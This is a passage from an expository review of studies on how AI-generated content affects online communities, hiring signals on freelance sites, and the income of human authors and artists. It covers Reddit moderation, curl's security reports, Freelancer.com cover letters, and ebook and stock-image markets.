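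Chakraborty and colleagues found that students felt more heard only in threads with the ordinary agents, where they rated this 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in both other groups. The ordinary agents asked more questions and used "I" or "my" in 7% of their comments, compared with 94% for the characters. Perhaps being asked about your own story makes you feel more heard than reading somebody else's. The gain could also be chance, since each group had only three threads and most of the other ratings showed no clear difference.

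*PeerPen* (2026) examines an AI writing tool for members of mental health support communities. A few participants predicted that once everyone knew such tools existed, readers would doubt every comment, including those a person wrote unaided, and wonder whether the writer had even read their post. The paper calls this "authorship spillover". The experiments on labels make the prediction plausible, but the researchers did not measure any loss of trust.

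### What moderators fear losing

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. In the summer of 2023, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023). The moderators' subreddits ranged from fewer than ten members to more than 32 million. Nine moderators complained that AI-generated content was of poor quality. A moderator of r/AskHistorians feared that answers with invented citations would undermine readers' trust in the whole community.

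Ten moderators feared losing human contact, a concern that better AI writing would not resolve. Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. One of its moderators pointed out that a post by ChatGPT doesn't express anyone's view, so there is no view to change. At r/WritingPrompts, where people practise writing stories, a moderator said that people lose that practice when they give the prompt to a chatbot. Other moderators accepted AI as an aid, for example to translate an answer that a German-speaking historian had written himself.

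Enforcing a ban on AI text takes time because members can post it in seconds, while a moderator has to read it to the end to judge it. Twelve of the 15 moderators looked for telltale wording, six checked the person's account and past posts, and six pasted text into detectors, which they did not fully trust. Some watched a member for a while before acting, because a false accusation can drive an honest person away. Seven shared the work with ordinary members, but that can lead members to accuse one another, which one moderator of a political subreddit considers uncivil.

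Seven moderators said AI posts had become less common after they made rules, and three said AI had added to their workload. The moderators could count only the posts they noticed, and most were confident in their methods even though the usual cues mislead most readers. The r/news moderator who gave the study its title was more doubtful. The researchers chose subreddits that restricted AI, so the interviews don't show how common these worries are.

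### Rules about AI

*AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) compared 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The number with a rule about AI rose from 1,348 to 2,808, still only 1.2% of the total. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

Of the 4,458 AI rules in a wider sample from 2024, 55% were outright bans, 24% were bans with exceptions, and 18% dealt with disclosure. Subreddits about art or celebrities made up nearly a third of those with AI rules but only 6% of those with other rules. Support communities rarely had AI rules, although their members have the most to lose if sympathetic replies turn out to be automated. Many of these communities may rely on unwritten norms or have seen little AI-generated content.

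People who like AI don't necessarily want AI-written posts. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI discuss their relationships with chatbots, yet the subreddit requires posts to be at least 95% human-written outside designated threads, according to *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025). *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes another way to avoid conflict, r/aiArt's ban on asking whether somebody made an image with AI.

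*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that social media companies usually extend their existing rules on spam or abuse to AI-generated content instead of writing separate ones. Those rules don't cover a polite, accurate post that a community objects to because AI generated it.

Some people work together to detect AI-generated content. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) describes r/RealOrAI, where members submit pictures, videos or sound clips and judge them together, and anyone who says "AI" must explain why. Requiring reasons makes careless accusations harder, but judging each item this way takes many people's time.

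### A magazine that reads everything

Editors who accept work from strangers face the same imbalance as moderators. *Clarkesworld*, which pays for science fiction stories and considers unknown writers, can receive more than 12,000 submissions a year, according to Gizmodo's *Flood of AI-Generated Stories Prompts Sci-Fi Magazine to Shut Down Submissions*. The magazine's editor, Neil Clarke, used to see about ten reworked copies of other people's stories a month. By mid-February 2023, 38% of submissions were spam, according to Newser.

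Clarke closed submissions on 20 February. By then the magazine had received 700 genuine stories and 500 machine-written ones, he said in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023). Even at five minutes each, rejecting the 500 would take an editor about 42 hours. Clarke had written that chatbots encouraged more people to try this "side hustle" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

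He had no good way to keep out AI-written stories. In Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023), he called detectors unreliable and said that a submission fee would shut out too many genuine authors. Closing submissions stopped the AI-written stories but shut out every genuine author, including newcomers with few other places to sell a story. Uncanny Magazine also received 2,800 stories in a two-week window and named AI as a big reason for the number.

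### Bug reports to curl

The volunteers and paid developers behind curl, a free program for transferring data, can't stop accepting security reports so easily, because a flaw could affect many of its perhaps thirty billion installations, including those in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, has published figures that show how the burden of handling these reports changed as AI improved.

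| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | 3 to 4 a week (September) | Under 5% |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Not given |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | Not given |

In 2025 many of the security reports sent to the curl project described flaws that an AI had made up. Each report could occupy several of the security team's seven members for hours or days, as Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. The project paid rewards for real flaws, which gave people a reason to send in doubtful reports. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*.

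Stenberg first tried to discourage careless reporters. According to LWN, he asked them to declare any AI use, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. He also ridiculed them in public, which helped a little. At the end of January he ended the rewards because he suspected that money was a large part of the problem. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because similar projects that also paid, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no comparable rise.

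The false reports practically stopped in spring 2026, but the total number of reports kept growing. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), on Stenberg's blog, says that nearly every report by then involved AI and that most were very good. Ending the rewards may have put off the worst reporters, while better AI tools probably explain why the others' reports became accurate.

The team's workload grew as the reports improved. When it received 3.5 reports a week and confirmed under 5% of them, it had a real flaw to fix less than once every five weeks. It now receives seven a week and confirms 15%, so each week it has one flaw to fix and about six other reports to assess, compared with just over three before. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that he can't ignore the reports, because a flaw endangers users no matter who or what found it.

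The later remedies therefore share the work among more people or limit it. Since 26 October 2026 the team has handled less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help. Stenberg (2026) acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit them. Each contributor may now have only two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they use AI (Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026). Stenberg has so far rejected a fee, partly for the same reason as Clarke.

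The curl team also received reports from an Anthropic scanning service it had signed up for. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg describes an email of 5 November in which the service reported 45 suspected flaws at once, rating 44 of them as low severity. He thought other people with AI tools would probably have found the flaws anyway.

In a survey of people who review proposed code changes, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 65% had less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human-written ones, while 11% had more. Reviewers who had seen more AI-written changes were only slightly less wary. Moderators can't test whether a condolence is sincere the way reviewers can test code.

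### Constant doubt, withdrawal and fatigue

Records of people's behaviour show little sign that they constantly suspect accounts of being automated. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analysed 1.18 million checks made with Botometer, a free tool that estimated whether a Twitter account was automated. The checks date from September 2020 to June 2023 and exclude bulk searches by researchers and programs. About 83% of users made checks on only one day, and 1.1% did so on ten or more days. People made more checks during disputes in the news, most of all when Elon Musk argued with Twitter about bots in 2022.

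Most of those checks predate ChatGPT, and people can doubt an account without looking it up. The records also don't show whether the people who checked went on to post less.

Visits and new questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, fell after ChatGPT's release, while similar Reddit communities saw no such fall, according to studies described in both papers by Lloyd and colleagues. The researchers who did those studies think people could get quick answers from a chatbot but still went to Reddit for company, so doubt doesn't seem to be why people left Stack Exchange. One study found that a ban on AI-generated content reduced the number and quality of Stack Exchange's questions and answers.

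The clearest case of a community discovering a deception is r/changemyview. In 2025 its members learned that researchers had been posting AI-generated comments there without disclosing it, and Lloyd and colleagues report that members were outraged. Two years earlier, both of the subreddit's moderators who were interviewed had been only mildly concerned about AI. The outrage shows that members cared whether they were arguing with people, but only a comparison of how much they posted before and after the discovery could show whether they took part less.

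Claims that AI-generated content harms people's attention or wellbeing rest on opinion and personal accounts. Stenberg's account is the most detailed. In *The pressure*, written when curl was receiving more than one report a day, he describes working longer hours than ever, his wife's worry about it, and his own concern for his teammates. This is good evidence of strain on one maintainer, but most of the reports were accurate by then, so spotting fakes was no longer the main cause.

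## Whether writing still shows skill and effort

Strangers often judge a newcomer by her writing, because she has no reputation yet. An employer reads her cover letter, an editor reads her first page, and an investor reads her analysis of a company. They learn something about her ability only if writing well still takes skill or effort.

### Why a tailored letter used to help employers

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can recognise able applicants before hiring them. He distinguished signals, such as education, which applicants can change, from indices, such as age and a past record, which they can't. Acquiring a signal takes money, time or unpleasant effort, and the signal separates able applicants from the rest only if the able need less of these to acquire it.

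Suppose 20 of 100 applicants for programming work are skilled, and being thought skilled by employers is worth 15 units of effort to any applicant. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes a skilled worker 5 units, because she quickly sees what the job involves, and takes an unskilled one 20. A skilled worker gains 10 by sending a letter and an unskilled one would lose 5, so only the skilled send one. Employers can then rely on the letter as a sign of skill, even if the job involves no writing.

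If AI lets both skilled and unskilled workers write a tailored letter with almost no effort, all 100 applicants send one. One sender in five is skilled, the same share as among all applicants, so employers learn nothing from the letter. If they reward every sender for a one-in-five chance of being skilled, each receives 3. As in the lemons argument, skilled workers then earn only the average reward, so their gain falls from 10 to 3, while an unskilled worker's gain rises from nothing to 3.

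A smaller fall in cost does less damage. If AI only halved the two costs, to 2.5 and 10, some unskilled workers would start sending letters, and each additional one would make a letter worth less. No more would join once ten were sending them. Twenty of the 30 senders would then be skilled, so a letter would be worth 15 × 20/30 = 10, which is what it would cost an unskilled worker. Employers would still learn something from a letter.

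Losing the signal also saves effort. In the example, the 20 skilled workers spend 100 between them on letters, so applicants as a group are better off by that amount once letters are free. Spence described cases in which everyone, including skilled workers, would prefer a market without signals. He also showed that employers can go on requiring a signal that doesn't distinguish skilled applicants from unskilled ones. If employers assume anyone who sends no letter is unskilled, every applicant will send one, and employers will never find out the assumption is wrong.

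### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested the theory on Freelancer.com, where workers around the world compete for short jobs. Their data, from January 2021 to July 2024, cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Each application contains a price and a short written proposal. The site also records how long a worker takes to apply after opening the job description, which is a rough measure of effort. Before ChatGPT, workers took about a minute and a half on average.

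To measure tailoring, the researchers had Meta's Llama 4 model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. They gave the five job-specific scores double weight, but set them to zero if the worker had sent an almost identical proposal elsewhere, and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. In a check on a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

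Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering her price by $26. General polish made no clear difference, so employers valued signs that she had engaged with their job. They had good reason to, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating.

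In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes the proposal for them. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, more than twice the earlier average for all proposals. Workers who spent longer on these proposals scored lower, a reversal of the earlier link between effort and score.

| | Before ChatGPT | Late March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
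| Price cut with the same effect as 1 SD more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut with the same effect as a reputation score 1 SD higher | $28 | $46 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | None |

The last row covers only workers who won a job, so it may understate how well tailoring once predicted good work. Even so, employers in 2024 still gave some weight to tailoring when it no longer predicted good work. In Spence's theory, employers correct such beliefs by seeing how their hires perform. But the average employer in these data posted fewer than two jobs in each period, so it had little chance to learn this way.

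### Who gets hired when letters say nothing

To isolate the effect of cover letters, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from the letters. Simply comparing the years before and after ChatGPT wouldn't isolate this effect, because AI may also have changed how coders work and which tasks people pay them to do. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The largest drop, 24%, was among able workers who also needed high pay, because they had relied on their letters to justify their prices.

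The simulated market as a whole changed much less. The average winning price fell by 5%, from $108 to $103, and the share of jobs filled fell from 40.9% to 40.2%. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower prices made up for weaker workers.

Reputation could not replace letters in the simulation. Employers could still see workers' ratings, their countries and how soon they had applied, but together these explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Workers with similar ratings still differed greatly in ability.

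However, Galdin and Silbert inferred "ability" from the effort workers chose to put into their proposals, so it covers only the part of ability that proposals could reveal. Ratings may be a good guide to other things, such as reliability. In the same data, workers with higher reputation scores were more likely to earn five stars, even when their proposals were equally tailored. The 19% is also an estimate from a model, and nobody has counted the able workers who lost jobs this way.

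### A weaker signal in a stable market

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026), a study of the same website, is more reassuring. The researchers analysed 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely the distinctive words in a letter matched those in the job description. By comparing workers with and without access to the AI button, they estimated that using it raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters benefited most from access.

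After the button's launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from employers) weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for the rest. Workers who wrote their own letters therefore probably lost part of the reward for writing a good one, though some letters written without the button may have been written with ChatGPT. Employers who had hired on the site in the previous three months reduced the weight they gave tailoring by about half, and other employers reduced it by just over a quarter. This fits Spence's idea that employers learn from experience.

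Employers gave more weight to reputation instead, and the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22%. The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project did not visibly change, and the prices workers asked for and received did not visibly change either.

Both sets of findings can be true, because a market can make the same number of matches at the same prices while different people get the work. Suppose 100 employers each hire a programmer for $110, both before and after the change. If 20 of them now hire someone less able, the number of hires and the average price stay the same. Cui and colleagues looked at completed projects, which mediocre programmers can also deliver, but did not measure the ability of the people hired.

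The two studies also differ in how much AI use they consider. Cui and colleagues followed the market for five months after the launch, when workers used the button for 17% of letters. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which no letter is informative, and even then found only small overall changes. Any real fall in prices during those five months would probably have been well under 5% and easy to miss in weekly averages.

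The remaining disagreement is about how well reputation replaces a letter. It seems to work tolerably, since the completion rate has held steady, but the 3% figure suggests that it misses most of what letters used to reveal. Independent experts could settle this by grading finished programs from before and after the launch without knowing their dates.

### When AI help reveals ability

AI does not always make writing less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, describe the quality of a pitch, such as a cover letter or business plan, as a sum:

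*pitch* = *effort* + *expertise* + *AI boost* + *chance*.

Evaluators see only the combined result of a writer's skill and AI's help, so how well a pitch shows skill depends largely on who gets the larger boost from AI. Suppose an expert's pitch would rate 8 without AI and a novice's would rate 5. If AI adds 1 to the expert's rating and 3 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 3 to 1, and chance can easily hide it. If the boosts are reversed, the gap grows to 5.

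In one study, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. When writers could use ChatGPT, the evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%, because novices gained slightly more from it than experts did. The evaluators' demand for costlier evidence, such as background checks, rose by 6% to 9%. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, experts gained more than novices and the evaluators became more accurate, presumably because weak English had been hiding what these experts knew.

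In the model, evaluators can also treat polish as a warning if they know that AI helps novices so much that their pitches become the more impressive ones. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar reversal in research papers. More complex writing went with better marks from reviewers for human-written manuscripts, but worse marks for AI-assisted ones. A busy reader could use that pattern only if she knew which manuscripts were AI-assisted, and authors who expect to lose trust by admitting AI use have a reason not to tell her.

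### Longer posts on LinkedIn

LinkedIn readers seldom find out how good a post's author is at her job, so they have less chance than employers to learn that fluent writing now takes little skill or effort. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how they respond. The study covers 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. A detector called EditLens scored each post from 0 to 1 for AI writing or editing.

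Among posts by the same author, those scoring 0.1 higher for AI use had 1.5% more engagement (reactions and comments combined), or about one extra reaction or comment on a typical post. The score is an imperfect measure of AI use, since posts from before ChatGPT averaged 0.39, compared with 0.50 for recent ones.

Nearly all of the extra engagement is associated with the form of the posts. Posts with higher AI scores were longer and contained fewer links. A post twice as long as the author's others received 24% more engagement, and a post with a link received 17% less. Wu and colleagues calculated that length accounted for 60% of the association between AI writing and engagement, and links for 34%. Ten features together accounted for 92%, and once the researchers controlled for them, the AI score hardly predicted total engagement.

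Higher engagement does not show that readers trust the author more. A reaction takes one click, and a comment may be an objection or a request. In one popular post, the author offered to send something to anyone who commented "TRUST", and Wu and colleagues count every such reply as engagement. They also did not measure how many people saw each post, so some posts may have had a larger audience. Authors may use AI mainly for the posts they most want to spread, which would produce the same pattern even if AI made no difference.

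Readers also weren't told about the AI use, so their reactions don't show how they would have treated an author who disclosed it. The readers Joos and colleagues asked directly said they trusted polished posts about as much as the originals.

Authors nevertheless have an incentive to use more AI. Those whose average score rose by at least 0.1 over the period received 5.6% more engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often. A long post used to show that its author had spent time on it. If readers still respond to length as they did then, they may be rewarding effort the author didn't make.

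### Investment articles and experienced names

Investors seem to discount AI-assisted writing. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarises research by Mark Bradshaw and colleagues on about 76,000 articles from Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish analyses of companies. The share of AI-assisted articles rose from 1.6% to 13.5% after ChatGPT's release, then fell steeply once the site enforced a ban in 2023. The researchers found that trading was 15.6% higher in the ten minutes after a human-written article was published than in the ten minutes before, compared with 8.0% higher for AI-assisted articles.

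AI-assisted articles by contributors who had been on the site for at least 18 months moved the market significantly more than those by people who had joined in the months after ChatGPT's release. The comparison can't show whether investors trusted familiar names, as the adaptation view would predict, or whether the experienced contributors knew more and corrected the AI's mistakes.

AI-assisted articles had some value despite the weaker reaction to them. At the peak of AI use, contributors covered 47% of companies, up from about 40%, and many of the additions were small firms that analysts had neglected. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, by Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, found that the tone of AI-assisted posts on Seeking Alpha predicted later share returns, so the posts seem to have contained information that prices did not yet fully reflect. The paper also found signs that AI use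 distorted beliefs on WallStreetBets, a more freewheeling forum, so investors can't judge AI-assisted analysis the same way on every platform.

### What replaces writing, and who loses

A work history is harder to fake than a letter because workers can't change how earlier jobs turned out, but it doesn't help people who have none. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of applicants who had never won a job on the site was 71% before ChatGPT and 84% afterwards. Newcomers can still try to attract a first employer by charging very little. Galdin and Silbert estimate that more than a quarter of workers would accept a job at a loss, probably to build a reputation. Able newcomers who can't afford to do that may never win a first job.

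Live tests would serve these newcomers better. An unskilled programmer can't easily pass a test in which someone watches her solve a problem without AI. But tests take employers' time, and the average coding job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT, up from 29 before. Galdin says in a Tuck School of Business article, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, that employers receive around 60 within a few minutes. Giving each of 63 applicants a half-hour test would take more than 31 hours, for a job that pays about $108.

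Employers will therefore test only a few people, at least for small jobs. If they choose those few by reputation, newcomers never get to show what they can do. Longer testing is easier to justify for a permanent post, but it favours people who can spare the time and perform well while being watched.

Employers could also rely more on characteristics that workers can't change, such as where they live. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers preferred workers from non-English-speaking European countries to otherwise similar workers from South Asia, and that this preference was worth about $75. They can't tell how much of it is prejudice and how much reflects differences in ability that their model doesn't capture. Hiring shifted little between such groups in their simulation, but they held employers' preferences fixed, so this doesn't rule out more stereotyping.

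Careful writing may still help a little. In Cui and colleagues' data, workers sent more than three-quarters of AI-written letters within a minute of generating them. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a letter, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher; the average chance was 0.44%. The extra editing may have improved the letter, or workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them.

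Freelancer.com shows employers every worker's past ratings. Cui and colleagues point out that people looking for a first job, and students applying to college, may have nothing comparable. For them, losing the written application as a signal could do more harm than it did on Freelancer.com.

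## Whether human authors keep their readers and income

Authors who sell their work to the public now compete with AI-generated works for buyers. These usually sell worse than human works, which partly supports the popular view that buyers ignore them. Tangermann (2026), in *The Economy Has Spoken*, called AI-generated works "economically almost valueless". Human authors can still lose money through dilution, in which works multiply faster than demand and each one gets less attention or income.

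### Who buys AI-generated 3D models

Tangermann's evidence comes from CGTrader, a marketplace where architects, game designers and film-makers buy 3D models. CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) reports that in the year to May 2026, AI-generated models made up 17.6% of uploads, but only 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue. Of customers surveyed, 20% had tried AI models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only with heavy editing, and 5% said they worked well. The company's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, said buyers want high quality and so tend to prefer human-made models, "at least at this point" (Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*).

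CGTrader announced that "human-made work won", but its headline figures compare AI's share of one year's uploads with its share of purchases from what seems to be the whole catalogue of more than two million models. CGTrader also reports that supply grew by 18.5%. If that refers to the whole catalogue, the AI-generated models uploaded that year made up less than 3% of everything on sale at the end of the year, so their 2.6% of purchases is close to what average models would get. The difference in price is clearer, with AI purchases bringing in only about 42% as much as other purchases on average. AI's share of purchases also rose during the year, from about 1% to 3.5%.

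Purchases on the site grew by only 5.1%. On the same reading of the supply figure, the average model sold about 11% less often than a year earlier, and average prices fell by 9.7%. AI can explain only part of these declines, because people made more than four-fifths of the new models. Prices fell most for the lowest-rated models, while the top-rated ones kept about two-thirds of the revenue from models not meant for 3D printing.

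### Fourteen thousand self-published novels

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on books. Its random sample covers 14,419 ebooks published between January 2023 and March 2026, nearly all self-published, in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime. It excludes books that had hardly sold at all. A major publisher supplied daily Amazon sales up to June 2026.

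The researchers ran the detector Pangram on the full text of every book and recorded the share of passages it flagged as AI text. They divided the books into those with no flagged passages, those with up to 25% flagged, and those with more than 25% flagged (called AI-heavy here). None of the books included a statement about whether it contained AI text.

| Text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
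|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

During the launch period, which covers any pre-orders and roughly the first 90 days on sale, an AI-heavy book sold on average about half as many copies as a book with no AI text. AI-heavy books were also rarer among the best sellers in that period, making up 10% of the top 5%.

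AI-heavy books accounted for almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Their share of new releases also rose, so the increase in sales doesn't show that readers came to like them more. The most successful AI-heavy book sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut. Eight AI-heavy books under one author's name earned $1.7 million.

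Chakrabarty and colleagues also ranked the 25 best-selling books in each genre. By 2026, AI-heavy books made up 31% of the new entries on these lists. The lists include only books in the sample, so they don't show how many AI-heavy books reached Amazon's own bestseller lists.

### How more books can mean less income for each

Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of sampled books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while their quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Average revenue per selling book therefore fell by about 54%. If the average book had earned $1,000 in the first quarter of 2023, for example, the average three years later would be about $464.

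This calculation exaggerates the fall, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. In the first quarter every book was new, but three years later most were old, and old books usually sell less. Suppose that 100 books come out every quarter, and that each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the thirteenth quarter, the 1,300 books earn $220,000 in total, or about $169 each. Revenue per book has fallen by 83%, although each new book earns as much as earlier books did when they were new.

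Comparing books over the same launch period avoids this problem. Revenue per book rose between the 2023 and 2024 releases, then fell, and in six of the eight genres the 2025 releases earned less per book than the 2023 releases. AI-heavy books could have caused that fall by earning less themselves, without reducing what other books earned. If 80 books earn $1,000 each and 20 new ones earn $500 each, the average drops to $900, even though the first 80 still earn $1,000 each.

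Chakrabarty and colleagues looked separately at books with no AI text. These books also earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of the eight genres. This is the study's best evidence of dilution, because low-earning AI books pulling down the average can't explain the decline.

### Why the cause is still uncertain

The evidence comes from comparing genres, not from an experiment, so something other than AI-heavy books may have reduced authors' revenue. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump is unlikely, because revenue per book with no AI text rose by 35% in the fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror group, where AI text arrived latest and was least common. But readers may have turned to fantasy for unrelated reasons, and this group is only one exception among eight. The rise in revenue in 2024, when AI text was already spreading, is also hard to explain by dilution alone.

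Books with no AI text held about 88% of the top-25 places in the months and genres with the fewest AI-heavy releases, compared with 63% where AI-heavy releases were most common. This gap is weaker evidence of lost sales than it appears, because some of it would arise even if human authors sold as many copies as before. When more of the available books are AI-heavy, more of the top 25 will be too.

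The group of authors who use no AI also changed, since nearly everyone belonged to it in early 2023 and many had left it by 2025. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that less successful authors were more likely to use AI. Their departure should have raised average revenue among the rest, so the true loss could be larger than it looks. If the most successful authors had left first instead, the average would have fallen without anyone losing money.

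The study's revenue figures also do not measure authors' income. Many of the books are in Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service whose readers borrow from a shared catalogue, and the sales data do not separate borrowing from buying. Books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than AI-heavy ones, but this lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with many Kindle Unlimited books. This could be because subscribers try unfamiliar books more readily when they pay nothing extra, but genres differ in many other ways.

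Publishers have an interest in these findings because they matter in court. In the US case *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that dilution could decide whether companies may train AI on copyrighted books without permission, but he had no evidence of it before him. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their results as evidence on that question, and a publisher supplied their sales data.

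They also found that successful AI-heavy books share more rare wording with existing books than successful books with no AI text do. They searched for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large archive of web text. Such phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy books, 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books with no AI text, and 19.1% in 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. The overlap doesn't prove copying from any particular book, and human genre writers evidently reuse a lot of wording too.

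### A more cheerful account of the same market

Reimers and Waldfogel studied all kinds of ebooks on Amazon, including non-fiction. They estimate that new English-language releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. According to a press report quoted by FlowingData, Amazon says its own figures do not show that much growth but would not share them. The researchers also ran the AI detector Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books and found AI text in more than half of those released in 2025.

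The researchers used the number of customer ratings as a stand-in for sales. Books with AI text had 5.9 ratings on average, compared with 81.9 for the others, and lower star ratings (4.22 against 4.46). The gap in the number of ratings is misleading because many of the human-written books had been on sale for longer. After adjusting for age and category, the researchers estimated that gap at about 61%.

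Much of the gap arises because authors who use AI tend to get fewer ratings anyway. In a separate sample from eight narrow categories, AI books released in 2023 had about 89% fewer ratings than other books. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the AI books had about 35% fewer. An author who switches to AI therefore seems to lose some readers, but far fewer than the overall comparison suggests.

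The researchers estimated that AI books raised the value readers got from new releases, beyond what they paid, by about 7% in 2025. Their later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), calls the gain only modest. It came mostly from books of middling popularity, since the additional releases did not improve the 200 most popular books in each category and month. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) argues that more middling books are a modest benefit as long as people can easily ignore the bad ones, and notes that many mystery readers are happy with a middling book.

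Reimers and Waldfogel also found no sign that AI had pushed out established authors. The number of human-written books and their ratings held steady, and authors who had started before 2023 published more. These results fit poorly with a large fall in readership but better with a fall in income per book, because authors who earn less from each book may write more of them to compensate. The two studies also cover different books, and the number of ratings does not measure what readers paid.

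### How works that sell badly can still do harm

Suppose that 100 human-written books sell 100 copies each, 10,000 in all. Then 300 AI-generated books arrive and sell only 10 copies each. It would be natural to say that buyers had rejected them. But together they sell 3,000 copies, and if half of those buyers would otherwise have chosen a human-written book, human authors lose 1,500 sales, or 15%. The general rule is

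*human sales lost* = *AI works* × *sales per AI work* × *share of those sales that replace a human one*.

Poor quality keeps the audience for each AI work small, but cheap production can make the number of works very high. On the music service Deezer, AI tracks draw only 1% to 3% of streams, so the possible loss to human musicians is still small. The hardest number to estimate is the share of AI sales that would otherwise have gone to human works, because it depends on what buyers would have done without AI works.

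### A stock-image site that let AI in

A natural experiment on a large website for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists use, comes closer to answering that. In December 2022 the site announced that artists could sell AI-generated images as long as they labelled them, and it put the policy into effect six months later. For legal reasons, it kept AI images out of searches involving brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used those searches as a comparison group:

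*effect of AI* = *change where AI images were allowed* − *change where they were not*.

Anything that affected the whole site equally, such as a fall in advertising, doesn't change the result of this calculation. The table gives the newest estimates, from Goldberg's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
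| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Buyers on this site bought AI images even though they could see the labels. The site charged the same for every image, so lower prices do not explain their choice. A journalist who needs a picture of someone filling up a car has little reason to care who made it. An image also only has to look right, whereas a model for 3D printing fails if its surface has a gap. This may be why the site's buyers accepted AI more readily than CGTrader's did.

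Human artists lost more than a quarter of their sales even though the market grew. This is the strongest evidence that AI-generated works can displace human ones, though the comparison has weaknesses. If artists who lost business turned to pictures of branded products, sales in the comparison group would have risen and the estimated loss would be too large. Goldberg and Lam tried other comparison groups and got broadly similar results. Some of the artists who appear to have left the market may also have switched to AI instead.

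In the 2025 estimates, the number of new images made without AI had already fallen by about 14% in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start, so competition was not the only cause. Some artists apparently gave up or cut back because of what they expected.

### Whether a known name protects an author

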